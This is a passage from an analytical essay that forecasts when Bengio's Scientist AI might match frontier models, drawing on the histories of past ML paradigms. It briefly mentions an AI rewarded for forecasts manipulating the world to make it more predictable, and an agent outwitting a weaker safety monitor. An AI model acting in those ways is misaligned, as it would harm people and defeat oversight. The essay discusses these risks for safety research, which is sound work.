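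Diffusion may also suit pictures better than text, apart from any difference in the methods it competed against. People write and read a sentence from its first word onward, but a picture has no natural first pixel. The compute penalty is good evidence for this explanation. Wang and colleagues gave diffusion and next-word models the same text and the same budget, and diffusion improved each time they made it more like left-to-right writing. Differences in funding can't explain a gap between two small models on equal terms. Accumulated know-how could explain some of it, because a better score and better designs cut the measured penalty by more than half within two years, even for blocks of 32, and researchers have been refining next-word models for many more years. Diffusion's success in images isn't permanent either. In March 2025 OpenAI replaced the diffusion model in ChatGPT's image generator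 with one that produces pictures piece by piece, as a language model produces text.

Diffusion language models were first tested on real text in 2021 and have not reached parity in the five years since, so they are an unfinished case. A forecaster who cares mainly about generation speed could say they reached parity in February 2025, with the first Mercury model.

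## What the six cases have in common and where they differ

Three of the methods in the six cases, including text diffusion, have not reached parity. The table below has eight rows for the six cases because diffusion has separate histories in images and text, and Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks started at different times.

| Paradigm | Idea | Demonstration | Parity | Years | What was missing | What carried over from the incumbent |
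|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 2014 | 2016 | 2017 | 1 | Very little | Objective, data, chips, attention |
| Support vector machines | 1964 | 1992 | 1998 | 6 | Somebody to combine two old ideas | Test data and ordinary workstations |
| Image diffusion | 2015 | 2015 | 2021 | 6 | A simpler loss and more researchers | Convolutional networks, photographs, graphics cards |
| Deep reinforcement learning | 1989 | 2013 | 2024 | 11 | A starting model good enough to earn rewards | The whole pretrained language model |
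| Neural networks | 1986 | 1989 | 2012 | 23 | Computing power and labelled photographs | Almost nothing |
| Text diffusion | 2021 | 2021 | None yet | 5 so far | A way to remove the compute penalty | Transformers, text, chips |
| Gaussian processes | 1950s | 1996 | None yet | 30 so far | Learned features and faster calculation | Almost nothing |
| Bayesian neural networks | 1992 | 1992 | None yet | 34 so far | A posterior that needs little extra computation | Network designs, training methods, data |

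Several of these dates are judgement calls. The neural network row does not count reading cheques as parity because the task is too small. For the same reason, the support vector machine row ends with text classification in 1998, not with the tie on digits in 1995. The deep reinforcement learning row starts with the Atari network, although TD-Gammon played excellent backgammon 21 years earlier. Gaussian processes were used in mining long before 1996, but an earlier start would only lengthen a wait that is already 30 years.

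### The median wait

The five finished rows took 1, 6, 6, 11 and 23 years, so their median is 6. This leaves out the three unfinished rows. The usual way to include them is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. It gives the share of paradigms still short of parity after t years:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

There is one factor for each year, up to t, in which at least one paradigm reached parity. For each of these years, n is the number of rows that had not reached parity just before it, and d is the number that reached parity during it. A row that has still not reached parity counts towards n only until its history ends.

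1. All eight rows are waiting until year 1, when transformers reach parity. The share still waiting falls to 7/8, or 87.5 percent.
2. Text diffusion has only five years of history, so it drops out before year 6. Six rows remain, and two of them, support vector machines and image diffusion, reach parity in that year. The share falls to 87.5 × 4/6 = 58.3 percent.
3. Four rows remain in year 11, when deep reinforcement learning reaches parity. The share falls to 58.3 × 3/4 = 43.8 percent.
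4. Three rows remain in year 23, when neural networks reach parity. The share falls to 43.8 × 2/3 = 29.2 percent.

The share drops below half in year 11, so the median is 11 years, almost twice the median for the successes alone. After year 23 only the two Bayesian rows are left. The estimate stays at 29 percent from then on and can't be used to predict whether or when those paradigms will reach the frontier.

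The result depends heavily on the judgement calls.

| Change to the rows | Median of successes | Median with unfinished rows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 11 |
| Support vector machines reach parity in 1995 | 6 | 11 |
| Deep reinforcement learning starts in 1992 | 6 | 23 |
| Neural networks reach parity in 1995, with the cheque reader | 6 | 6 |
| Neural language modelling (2003 to 2017) replaces transformers | 11 | 14 |

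Moving a single date can therefore double the median or nearly halve it. The standard margin of error is also wide. It runs from 7 to 81 percent for the share still waiting after 11 years, and from 6 years with no upper limit for the median. Even that margin assumes eight independent cases drawn at random. The cases were not drawn at random, and two of them are not independent, because reasoning models needed transformers.

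### Methods that stayed marginal

All six cases are famous, including the ones that have not succeeded. In *The Missing Interdiscipline*, Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog surveyed more than 40 works on the history of machine learning and found that popular histories give too much space to their authors' own past. Guyon's recollections of support vector machines and LeCun's of the years when neural networks had little support are valuable, but inventors of forgotten methods are less likely to be asked for theirs. At least three other paradigms drew serious effort and should also be counted.

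Capsule networks came from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the designers of AlexNet. An ordinary unit in a network outputs one number, whereas a capsule outputs a vector. The vector's length represents the probability that some object or part is in the picture, and its direction encodes features such as position, size and angle. Capsules for parts, such as wheels, pass their output to capsules for wholes, such as cars. Hinton and two colleagues had a working version in 2017. It matched the best results on handwritten digits with fewer weights than a convolutional network, was better at recognising distorted digits, and led to much further research.

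None of that research made the method work well on large datasets. *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best capsule network labelled 60 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly with its first guess, compared with 91 percent for the best transformer. A single AlexNet reached about 59 percent in 2012. Mitterreiter and colleagues trained 121 designs and found that the capsules hardly did what the theory required. In one network with 16 capsules per layer, only about six were active in the fourth layer, and the links between parts and wholes barely changed from one image to the next.

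Hierarchical temporal memory is a theory of how the cortex learns sequences, which the inventor Jeff Hawkins set out in a 2004 book. His company, Numenta, turned it into software and used it mainly to detect anomalies in streams of data. Numenta kept its main program, *NuPIC*, in maintenance for several years before archiving it in September 2023. The company now applies its neuroscience to deep learning, and a separate non-profit, the Thousand Brains Project, is still trying to build a new kind of AI from brain research. Numenta also created a public benchmark for anomaly detection. *A Comprehensive Forecasting-Based Framework for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Karami, Jalali and Ghassemi, 2025) compares four forecasting methods on all 58 of the benchmark's datasets. An LSTM did best, but hierarchical temporal memory was not among the methods tested.

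Spiking neural networks communicate in brief pulses, as nerve cells do, which is meant to use much less energy. *Adaptive Spiking Neurons for Vision and Language Modeling* (2026) reports that their accuracy on ImageNet images has risen from 75 percent to over 80, which is still about ten points below the best ordinary networks of 2022. Language has been harder. *The Sparsity Ceiling* (2026) compared a spiking language model with an ordinary recurrent network of the same design. The spiking model needed 3.45 bits to encode each character of text, against 2.62 for the ordinary one. It also trained about six times more slowly on a graphics card and, by the paper's accounting, used 4.6 times as much energy. Some developers avoid the difficulty by converting an ordinary network that is already trained, as *SymbolicLight V1* (2026) notes.

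We can add these three paradigms to the calculation as further unfinished rows. Capsule networks have waited nine years since their demonstration, and the other two have run on small tasks for more than 11 years. With eleven rows instead of eight, the median rises from 11 years to 23. Adding a few forgotten methods that have waited longer than 23 years would keep the share still waiting from ever falling below half, so there would be no median. The estimate is also generous to abandoned methods, because it assumes that methods that drop out of the calculation have the same prospects as those that stay. A method that nobody works on should count as never finishing, like the curriculum teams that gave up.

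### How many improvements hold up

Failures are easier to count among small changes to one method, because researchers can rerun them all under the same conditions. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) did this at Google for many proposed improvements to the transformer, in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* They rebuilt the proposals in one codebase and trained each variant on the same web text, usually with about the same number of weights or amount of computation as the original transformer. They tested the models on language understanding, summarisation, question answering and translation.

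Most of the changes did not help. The unmodified transformer finished pretraining with a loss of 1.838. Of 51 variants in the results, 15 finished lower, four of them by no more than 0.01. The changes that helped tended to be minor, such as a different activation function, or to make the model slower or larger. Others had been developed in the same software that Narang and colleagues used for the test. This suggests that a published gain can depend on details of the code that have little to do with the idea.

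Narang and colleagues tested whether different settings would help one design, the Universal Transformer, by trying 25 configurations. Two did better than the first attempt, but neither matched the ordinary transformer. The researchers also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the code, and all six who replied said it was correct.

Five years later the result was much the same. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Tencent tested 19 newer modifications on models with 1.2 billion weights. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found that two modifications improved average accuracy on 12 language tests, by at most 0.9 percentage points, and five made it clearly worse. One of the two that helped then failed to train at 3 billion weights in all three attempts. That leaves one clear success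 out of 19, although more tuning might have made a few of the others work.

These tests evaluated components rather than whole paradigms. They are most relevant to the transformer's row, since the transformer also began as a replacement for one part of an existing system. Its one-year figure shows how fast such a replacement can spread once it works, but only about one in ten seems to work at all.

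### Explanations and their exceptions

Researchers have several explanations for why some methods rise quickly. Each fits some of the rows, and each has at least one clear exception.

*The Hardware Lottery* argues that a method succeeds largely because it suits the chips and software of its day. Neural networks are its best example, and capsule networks may be another. Capsule networks run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on graphics cards and Google's TPUs, which favour the multiplication of large tables. In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019), Paul Barham and Michael Isard argue that engineers keep tuning their systems for five-year-old benchmarks, which makes new ideas harder to explore. A new method can be given its own chip, but *The Hardware Lottery* estimated in 2020 that this typically takes two to three years and costs $30 million to $80 million.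 A chip pays for itself only if people use it for more than three years, so a method that needs one has to look likely to last before the chip is built.

Hardware doesn't explain every case. Support vector machines rose on the same workstations as their rivals, and text diffusion still lags despite having suitable chips. Most text diffusion models are transformers, and filling many blanks at once makes better use of a graphics card than writing one word at a time. The concern in *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) that hardware built for transformers will hold text diffusion back is therefore unconvincing. Researchers also measure text diffusion's compute penalty in arithmetic operations, so a badly suited chip can't cause it.

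Another explanation is that a method spreads quickly if its advantage shows in a small experiment. Anyone with eight graphics cards could test the transformer in 12 hours, and image diffusion matched rival methods on tiny images a year before it beat them on large ones. But an early advantage isn't enough, since capsule networks had one on small images and Bayesian networks had one on small datasets. It isn't necessary either. Reinforcement learning would not have helped a small language model that never got an answer right, yet it became a standard stage of training for large ones. The choice of measurement also matters. Zhao and colleagues found that one change to the attention formula raised pretraining loss by only 2.4 percent but cut accuracy on the language tests by 16 points.

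Reusing existing tools saves time, but it does not by itself determine how long a paradigm takes to reach the frontier. Through the 1980s most AI researchers worked in LISP and Prolog, two programming languages designed for logic, and anyone who wanted to train a neural network usually had to write the program in a lower-level language. Convenient software for neural networks began to appear only around 2000. The transformer's developers, in contrast, could reuse almost everything from the systems it replaced. Bayesian neural networks have taken the longest of the six, even though their developers could always use the designs, data and software of ordinary networks. Support vector machines took six years, although their developers could reuse very little.

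A strong incumbent should slow a challenger down. This explains the difference between diffusion in images and in text well, but it doesn't explain the fastest and slowest successes. The transformer beat Google's recurrent translation system, a very strong incumbent, within a year. Neural networks took 23 years to beat the hand-designed features used in computer vision, which were a weak incumbent, at least by 2012.

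The number of researchers matters less than it seems, because people tend to arrive after a success. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a study of 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI conferences between 1993 and 2018, reports that publications on neural networks rose sharply in 2013, the year after AlexNet. By then, the small groups that kept neural networks going had already done the hard part. Capsule networks attracted many researchers without succeeding, while the support vector machine began with three people in a laboratory where everyone else was working on something different. Diffusion is the strongest example of neglect causing delay, since a few more researchers could probably have saved two or three years.

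A better guide may be whether the missing ingredient also helps the incumbent. Graphics cards helped neural networks far more than hand-designed features, and pretraining made reinforcement learning useful for language without creating a rival for the same job. But faster chips help next-word prediction as much as text diffusion, and ordinary networks as much as Bayesian ones. Waiting does not close those gaps unless somebody finds a more efficient method or conditions change to favour the challenger, as a shortage of fresh text would favour diffusion. This rule fits the slow rows well, but it was easy to make it fit because the outcomes were already known. It would have been hard to apply in 1995, when few people expected video games to pay for the chips that neural networks needed.

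### Benchmarks and concentration

Koch and Peterson think the way the field measures progress has also changed how paradigms compete. Until the 1980s, a few prominent researchers received large grants from DARPA, the US military's research agency, with little evaluation, and rival schools could not settle their disagreements. After funding collapsed, DARPA tried a cheaper method, which was to set a task, hold back some test data and compare every team's accuracy on it. In the first such contest, on speech recognition in 1987, a statistical system from the company BBN narrowly beat a rule-based one from Carnegie Mellon University. The following year, with five more teams competing, the statistical approach, which linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering", won easily.

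An unfashionable method can win on a benchmark of this kind even if no one is yet convinced that its theory is right. The benchmark also shortens the last stage of a paradigm's rise. Most entrants in the ImageNet contest switched to neural networks within a year of AlexNet, and they probably would not have switched so quickly in response to a philosophical argument about learning.

The drawback of benchmarks is that they favor the method that is already ahead. If publication depends on a record score, a young researcher's safest plan is to make a small improvement to the current best method. Koch and Peterson found that work on other methods stayed roughly level after 2013 while deep learning grew very rapidly, so the other methods' share of the field shrank. They call the result a monoculture, the farming term for growing a single crop. Funding reinforced the trend. In 2022 the US government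 spent over $6 billion on AI research, and Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion. Several of the 45 people Koch and Peterson interviewed said that large companies prefer the predictable gains from bigger models to the uncertain ones from new ideas.

Benchmarks can't be the only reason the field narrowed, because it had already used them for 25 years. In the 1990s and 2000s, support vector machines, decision trees, Bayesian models and neural networks all had supporters. Koch and Peterson explain this partly by the shortage of data and computing power, which kept the methods close in accuracy. Reviewers also still cared about theory and efficiency. Once deep learning could use graphics cards and large datasets much better than the other methods, the same scoring system began to reduce the variety of methods. Researchers may also have left the other methods simply because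 deep learning worked better, and publication counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

A new paradigm that can already win a contest should spread faster than it would have in 1990. Attracting people and money will probably be harder for a paradigm that is still behind or that, like Bayesian methods, has strengths the usual benchmarks don't measure.

### Mathematical appeal

Benchmarks also made researchers less drawn to elegant theory, which had been a poor guide to which paradigm would win. In the 1980s many computer vision researchers treated their subject as applied mathematics and worked on geometry, probability models and optimisation. Much of this was good mathematics, but the methods that succeeded at recognising objects in photographs were large neural networks that nobody could fully explain.

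The argument came up in public in 2017, when Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht accepted an award for random features, their method that had reduced the computation kernel machines needed ten years earlier. In their speech, they compared deep learning to alchemy. LeCun replied that avoiding a better-performing method for lack of a theory is like looking for lost keys under a street lamp when you know you dropped them elsewhere.

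The table mostly supports LeCun. Support vector machines had the best guarantees of any method in the 1990s, and Gaussian processes have exact formulas for their predictions, but neither leads today on images or language. Support vector machines did win users quickly, partly because of their theory. Theory also gave diffusion its starting point, but image diffusion caught up with adversarial networks on small images only after researchers simplified the loss that the theory prescribed.

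## Whether Scientist AI is a new paradigm or a new training objective

Scientist AI also began as theory, and a forecast of how long it will take to reach the frontier depends on which past cases it resembles. If it is a kind of Bayesian machine learning, the most similar methods have still not reached the frontier. If it is an ordinary neural network with a new training objective, the most similar methods are diffusion models, which have reached the frontier in images but not in text.

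### From two machines to one network

In the 2025 design, a world model would generate theories about what causes what, and an inference machine would average over them, weighting each by its posterior probability. The prior would favour short theories, with each extra bit needed to write a theory down roughly halving its prior probability.

Suppose two theories explain the data on a drug equally well, but one takes three more bits to write down. The shorter theory gets eight times the weight. If it implies a 2 percent chance of a dangerous side effect and the longer one implies 50 percent, the right answer is (8 × 2 + 1 × 50) / 9, or about 7 percent. Ordinary training could produce a model that uses only the shorter theory and outputs 2 percent.

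Neural networks would have to learn to sample good theories and to approximate the average. As of 2025, researchers had tried this only in narrow fields, with theories short enough for a network much smaller than a leading language model to handle. A forecaster who saw only that design could reasonably have grouped it with the other Bayesian methods.

The version LawZero released in July 2026 looks more like a language model. Bengio and colleagues now build the system around one network, the Predictor, which estimates how probable a statement is in a given context. A second trained component, the Explainer, generates unobserved statements that might account for the case, and the Predictor estimates the probability of each.

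### One false claim, step by step

A language model learns to predict text, so it learns what people tend to write. Most text in Scientist AI's data is instead recorded as a "communication act", with a named source and a date. Only direct measurements, outputs of executed programs, and proven statements count as facts.

Bengio and colleagues give the example of a claim from the Flat Earth Society, whose website explains gravity by saying that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. With invented probabilities, training on it would go roughly like this:

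1. Software turns the web page into the statement "The Flat Earth Society FAQ stated in 2025: The Earth is constantly accelerating upward". This record is true, although the claim inside it is false.
2. The Explainer proposes statements that could account for the record. The design forces it to include the claim itself, "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward". It might add "The society needs a substitute for gravity".
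3. The Predictor estimates the probability of the claim from everything else in the data, such as satellite measurements. Say this is one in a million.
4. It also estimates how probable the record would be if the claim were true (0.9) and if it were false (0.6, because the society would defend its beliefs anyway).
5. By Bayes' rule, the odds on the claim rise by a factor of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, to 1.5 in a million.

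Training would penalise answers that conflict with this arithmetic, though the network would not do it explicitly. If a thousand other websites then copied the sentence, the probability would hardly change, because people would copy it about as often whether or not it was true. A next-word model would get a thousand more examples in which that sentence is the right continuation.

After training, a user can ask about the claim in either form. The Predictor should give a high probability to "The society will repeat this claim next year" and almost none to "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward".

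The example shows the mechanism more clearly than the benefit, because current models already reject most conspiracy theories. Rob Wiblin pointed this out when he interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. Bengio largely agreed and said that the harder cases are errors most people share, such as common prejudices.

Before the system releases an answer, separate software uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm with and without its release. The software compares the two probabilities in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). If releasing the answer raises the probability of harm from 0.1 to 0.3 percent, the log-odds rise by 1.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would withhold the answer.

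### What carries over

| Part | Current language models | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Transformer | Transformer, or whatever works best |
| Search for weights | Gradient descent | Gradient descent |
| Raw data | Web pages, books, code | Mostly the same |
| Data format | Plain text | Statements labelled as claims or facts |
| Training objective | Predict the next word | Match the posterior probability of each statement |
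| Unobserved statements | Not required | The Explainer proposes them and the Predictor judges them |
| Reinforcement learning on outcomes | A standard stage | Forbidden for the Predictor |

Scientist AI keeps the model type and most of the tools of the current paradigm but replaces the objective and the data format. It is therefore closer to a new training objective than to a new paradigm, although two important parts of it are unfinished.

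One of these is the software that labels the data. Bengio and colleagues list what it must do but give no completed algorithm. When Wiblin suggested having existing language models label who said what and collect well-verified facts, Bengio said that was the plan. The other is the objective, which Bengio and colleagues define mainly by its properties. It must be zero when the Predictor's answers equal the posterior and positive otherwise. Nobody can calculate the posterior for questions about the world in general, so a large part of the remaining work is turning this definition into something a computer can minimise.

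The ban on reinforcement learning is also a bigger change than one row of a table suggests. Bengio proposes it because an AI rewarded for accurate forecasts could gain by making the world easier to predict. Developers are not even allowed to choose between saved versions of the network based on which one's predictions came true after release. They can add those outcomes to the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary records.

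Scientist AI thus omits the stage of training that made DeepSeek's model much better at mathematics. It can still learn from checked proofs and programs, and from records of what other AI agents did and what happened next. Nobody knows how much of the lost improvement training on this data would recover.

### The case for a short wait

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that Scientist AI will not take a decade because it is "very close to the current design". It could directly use any improvement in network design, memory or training efficiency, and he does not expect training to cost much more. He also compares the new objective to pretraining, which works more reliably than reinforcement learning.

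The July paper supports this by arguing that the Predictor would lose none of a language model's expressive power. Given the beginning of a text, a programmer can define one statement for each possible next word, which is true if the text continues with that word. The Predictor's probabilities for these statements are the usual next-word probabilities. Bengio and colleagues conclude that a good Predictor with the same architecture, data and computation as a language model must retain the information the language model has, but they have not tested this.

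The argument shows that the Predictor could represent the same knowledge, but not that it would learn that knowledge equally fast. Text diffusion models, for example, also use transformers and ordinary text, yet they have a large compute penalty.

Bengio expects Scientist AI to be more capable than a current model trained on the same data with the same computation. One reason is that it reasons in statements with probabilities, somewhat like the lines of a proof. If each step in a three-step argument has a 90 percent chance of being true given the steps before it, the chance that all three are true is 73 percent. A language model's written reasoning has no such check and can include steps that only sound convincing. The other reason is that a model that has learned causes should perform better in unfamiliar situations, since physical laws stay the same when circumstances change.

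Both reasons are plausible, but no experiment with Scientist AI supports them yet. The argument for building structure into capsule networks was also sensible, but they failed on large datasets. Scientist AI would also have to beat current models that have been trained with reinforcement learning.

### Why companies have not adopted it

Wiblin told Bengio he was a little sceptical that the method would be more capable, because if it were, companies would be investing more in it. Bengio replied that the companies probably did not understand it, since he had not yet published the mathematics. He also said that competition keeps them focused on small improvements to the current recipe, and that they lack attention more than money.

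This is believable, since researchers also neglected neural networks and diffusion for years. But the mathematics has been public since July 2026, so the first part of Bengio's answer weakens with time. A simpler explanation is that Scientist AI has no result for a company to copy, whereas a small team could quickly check that the transformer worked.

Wiblin suggested that a company losing the current race might have more reason to gamble on a different method. Bengio found this plausible, but neither named a company.

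### Whether the plan can work at all

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post about the 2025 design, calls the plan "not doable". Its main argument is that an AI cannot learn cause and effect without acting. For example, ice cream sales and drownings rise together because hot weather increases both, but more data on sales and drownings would not reveal that cause. The critic adds that researchers have tried for decades to build a formal language that describes reality, and that training on human text would bring back the human-like characters Bengio wants to avoid.

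One commenter replied that some causal assumptions are easy to obtain, such as that causes usually precede effects and that people are usually right when they describe causes. The critic answered that a system relying on such assumptions could only index what people already know.

The objection about causes seems too strong. Reports of randomised trials contain causal evidence even for readers who took no part in them, and Scientist AI's data would include many of these reports. It would still depend on other people for new experiments. Bengio wants to build an agent on top of the Predictor that picks the experiments likely to reduce its uncertainty most, with the guardrail blocking harmful ones. The July paper leaves that agent for later work, so an AI that explores freely might learn faster.

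The current version largely avoids the problem of a formal language by using ordinary sentences. The labels on the data are an untested answer to the worry about human-like characters.

### Conditions in the safety paper

The July paper also limits its accuracy results to cases "with enough data and computation", but doesn't specify how much is enough. A method could meet this condition and still need a hundred times as much computation as its rivals.

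The results also assume that the factual form of a statement keeps its meaning in fields where the data contain almost only claims, such as psychology and politics. The network learns how to express a fact from proofs and program outputs, and must then apply that form to statements about people's motives. Wiblin could imagine this either working well or failing. Bengio said that a failure would show up as low confidence, with probabilities far from 0 and 1. That is the right behaviour for a guardrail, but a system that gives uncertain answers to most questions involving people would not match the best language models.

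The central safety result is a bound:

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

A Predictor counts as dangerous if the risk of a specified harm stays above a set limit even with the guardrail in place. R is the largest share of dangerous networks among randomly initialised ones with about the same loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most R times C, so if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, it would be at most one in a million.

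Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot slowly harms 100 users by sending each of them 100 harmful messages, all of which the guardrail must wrongly approve. If each error had a 1 percent chance and were independent of the others, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this number is only an illustration. Real errors would probably not be independent, since a network that misjudges one manipulative message is likely to misjudge similar ones. The bound does not assume independence, but nobody can calculate R or C in practice. Tests alone could not prove that R is small, though they could show that it is too large.

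The paper also leaves out deliberate misuse, honest mistakes and agents built on top of the Predictor. Leaving out agents matters most for reaching the frontier, because most commercial demand is for agents.

### How far back it branches off

The writer Scott Alexander suggests judging how long a new approach will take by how much of the current one must be discarded. He makes this argument in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), in response to people who think human-level AI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm. He treats the history of AI as a family tree, with neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, transformers in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024.

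To estimate the wait for an equally large advance, he uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it already has. It gives nine more years for an advance as big as the transformer and 16 for one as big as deep learning. He also gives a 25 percent chance of a wait of no more than three or five years respectively. These figures fit a simple formula in which the chance of waiting more than t further years is

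T / (T + t)

where T is the number of years since the last such advance. For T = 9, this is 50 percent at nine years and 75 percent at three.

Scientist AI is a fairly recent branch of this tree. It splits off after the transformer, which it keeps, and before the chatbots of 2022, whose reinforcement learning it does not use. But Alexander's formula estimates the time needed to find an unknown paradigm, and Bengio has already proposed this one. A recent branch can also take a long time to catch up, since text diffusion keeps the transformer too and has been behind for five years.

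Alexander also notes that companies spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT building larger models, and that they now have the computing power to scale up a new method quickly. He thinks leading companies will not risk a new paradigm while the current one keeps improving. If he is right on both points, Scientist AI could advance quickly once a large company backed it, but that backing might take a long time to come. Safety could give companies a reason to switch earlier. Bengio argues that they would gain commercially from a method that was both safe and competitive, and that governments would find it easier to regulate AI if such a method existed.

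### Training from scratch or converting an existing model

LawZero can train the Predictor from scratch, which keeps the mathematical guarantees, or fine-tune an existing language model with the new objective and data, which needs far less computation but loses the guarantees. The safety argument depends on starting from random weights, because networks capable of a complicated harmful plan are extremely rare among them. A pretrained model doesn't meet that condition, since it has already learned to imitate people, including people who deceive.

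Bengio told 80,000 Hours how LawZero would test each route. It would train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It would also fine-tune a larger pretrained model, preferably one that has not had reinforcement learning, and measure whether deception falls as fine-tuning continues. Bengio thinks the fine-tuned version would probably be safe enough in practice, and hopes good results would persuade others to pay for a full-scale model trained from scratch.

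LawZero has already run into a problem with the second test. When it fine-tuned freely available models on almost anything, most of them scored lower on standard benchmarks. Bengio suspects their developers trained them too closely to those benchmarks. Fine-tuning may also have eroded real skills, as OpenAI's preference training at first did with GPT-3. Either way, LawZero will find it hard to show that its objective does not make a model less capable.

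The commercial plans mostly follow the shorter route. A LawZero executive told The Logic that the organisation hopes to build its method into the models of companies such as Cohere, a Canadian language-model developer. Bengio expects the guardrail to need less computation than a general model because it only has to predict harm. But he warns that an agent could outwit a monitor less intelligent than itself, so a small guardrail may not be enough for the most capable agents.

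LawZero does not appear to have published results from a working Predictor by early December 2026. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the July paper, proposes experiments but reports no results. In November, Be Giant still put the first working products in 2027. Scientist AI therefore has an idea date of 2025 but no demonstration date, and its maturation time has not started.

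### The closest past cases

| Feature of Scientist AI | Most similar case | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| New objective for a transformer, with mostly the same text | Text diffusion | Behind after five years, with a compute penalty |
| Posterior probabilities as the target | Bayesian neural networks | Behind after 34 years |
| Further training of an existing model | Reinforcement learning for language models | Four years from GPT-3 to o1 |
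| Mathematical guarantees | Support vector machines | Quick success, then overtaken |
| Reasoning with a built-in structure | Capsule networks | Worked on small images only |

Text diffusion is the best match for a Predictor trained from scratch. The transformer reached the frontier quickly, but it is a poor match because it changed the network and kept the training objective, whereas Scientist AI keeps the network and changes the objective.

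Scientist AI shares vocabulary with Bayesian neural networks but would make predictions differently. It would train one network to output posterior probabilities directly, as in the simulated coin example, so it would not have to run many networks for each prediction. Unlike the network in that example, it would have to learn from labelled text and the Explainer's guesses instead of simulations. Izmailov's group found that good accuracy in Bayesian neural networks does not show that their probabilities are close to the true posterior, and the same would apply to Scientist AI.

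Reinforcement learning is the better comparison for the fine-tuning route because it also builds on a pretrained model. It reached the frontier by making that model much better at tasks people cared about. Scientist AI's first aim is to make a model more honest without making it less capable, so a company that ranks models by benchmark scores would see no gain.

Better network designs will not close any gap between Scientist AI and its competitors, because the competitors can use them too. Scientist AI would become more competitive if structured reasoning turned out to need less computation, or if customers and governments began to require AI systems whose honesty can be verified.

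## How long Scientist AI might take

LawZero has not yet demonstrated Scientist AI, so nobody can calculate when it will match the best AI systems. Past cases, computing trends and budgets can still roughly bound how long it might take. These bounds are illustrative, because they rest on only a few past cases and on assumptions that are easy to dispute.

### Counting from the first demonstration

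In the survival estimate from the eight histories, about one paradigm in eight reached parity within three years of its demonstration, and about four in ten within six. Be Giant reported that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Counting from then, the same rates would give Scientist AI about a one in eight chance of reaching parity by 2030 and about a four in ten chance by 2033.

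| By | Years after demonstration | Eight histories | With three marginal paradigms added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 3 | 13% | 9% |
| 2033 | 6 | 42% | 29% |
| 2038 | 11 | 56% | 41% |
| 2050 | 23 | 71% | 61% |

The last column adds capsule networks, hierarchical temporal memory and spiking networks, none of which has reached parity. A two-year delay in the demonstration would make every date in the table two years later.

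The figure for 2030 depends on a single success, the transformer. With one success in eight, the standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from less than 1 percent to 53 percent. The transformer is also a poor match for Scientist AI because it kept the incumbent's training objective. None of the other seven reached parity before its sixth year, so 2033 is a more realistic early date for a Predictor trained from scratch.

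### Counting from the wait so far

A forecaster can also apply Lindy's law, which Scott Alexander used for paradigms that nobody has found yet, to Scientist AI itself. If people have already waited T years for a success, the chance that it comes within the next t years is

t / (T + t)

The formula treats today as equally likely to fall anywhere in the whole wait. Suppose the wait has lasted two years so far. It will end within three more years only if those two years are at least two fifths of the total. The chance of that is three fifths, or 60 percent.

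This reasoning assumes that success comes eventually, that nothing is special about today, and that the forecaster knows only how long the wait has been. All three assumptions are doubtful for Scientist AI, because it may never reach parity, LawZero has just secured far more money, and we know a good deal about how similar methods fared. A forecaster who sees an even chance that Scientist AI ever reaches parity should halve the resulting probabilities.

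The results also depend heavily on when the clock starts.

| Clock starts at | Years so far | Within 3 years | Within 6 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First practical Bayesian neural networks (1992) | 34 | 8% | 15% | 23% |
| First text diffusion on real text (2021) | 5 | 38% | 55% | 67% |
| Scientist AI proposal (2025) | about 2 | 60% | 75% | 83% |

We can test the 60 percent figure against the eight histories. Seven of the eight paradigms had not reached parity two years after their demonstrations. If each had a 60 percent chance of reaching it within three more years, about four should have done so. None did, or one did if the 1995 result on digits counts as parity for support vector machines. If the cases were independent and each had a 60 percent chance, the probability that none of the seven would reach parity is about 0.2 percent.

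The formula is therefore far too optimistic about young methods. Counting from the July 2026 paper, published five months ago, it would give Scientist AI an 88 percent chance of reaching the frontier within three years, simply because the paper is new. The 8 percent figure may be too pessimistic, since Scientist AI, unlike Bayesian neural networks, would not have to run many networks for each prediction. But 8 percent is much closer than 88 percent to the survival estimate of 9 to 13 percent.

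### A moving target

The best AI systems will keep improving while LawZero works. Suppose Scientist AI has a compute penalty of k. A Predictor trained with today's largest budget would then match a language model trained with 1/k of that budget, which is what the leading developers were using some years ago. If their training computation grows by a factor of g each year, the lag in years is

ln k / ln g

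For example, researchers measured a penalty of 16 for text diffusion in 2024. If computation grows fourfold a year, that penalty gives a lag of two years, because 4 × 4 = 16.

Growth has recently been faster than that. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of four to six. Epoch AI puts the average growth for AI models since 2010 at 4.4 times a year.

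| Compute penalty | Lag at 2.5-fold growth | At fourfold growth | At fivefold growth | At sixfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
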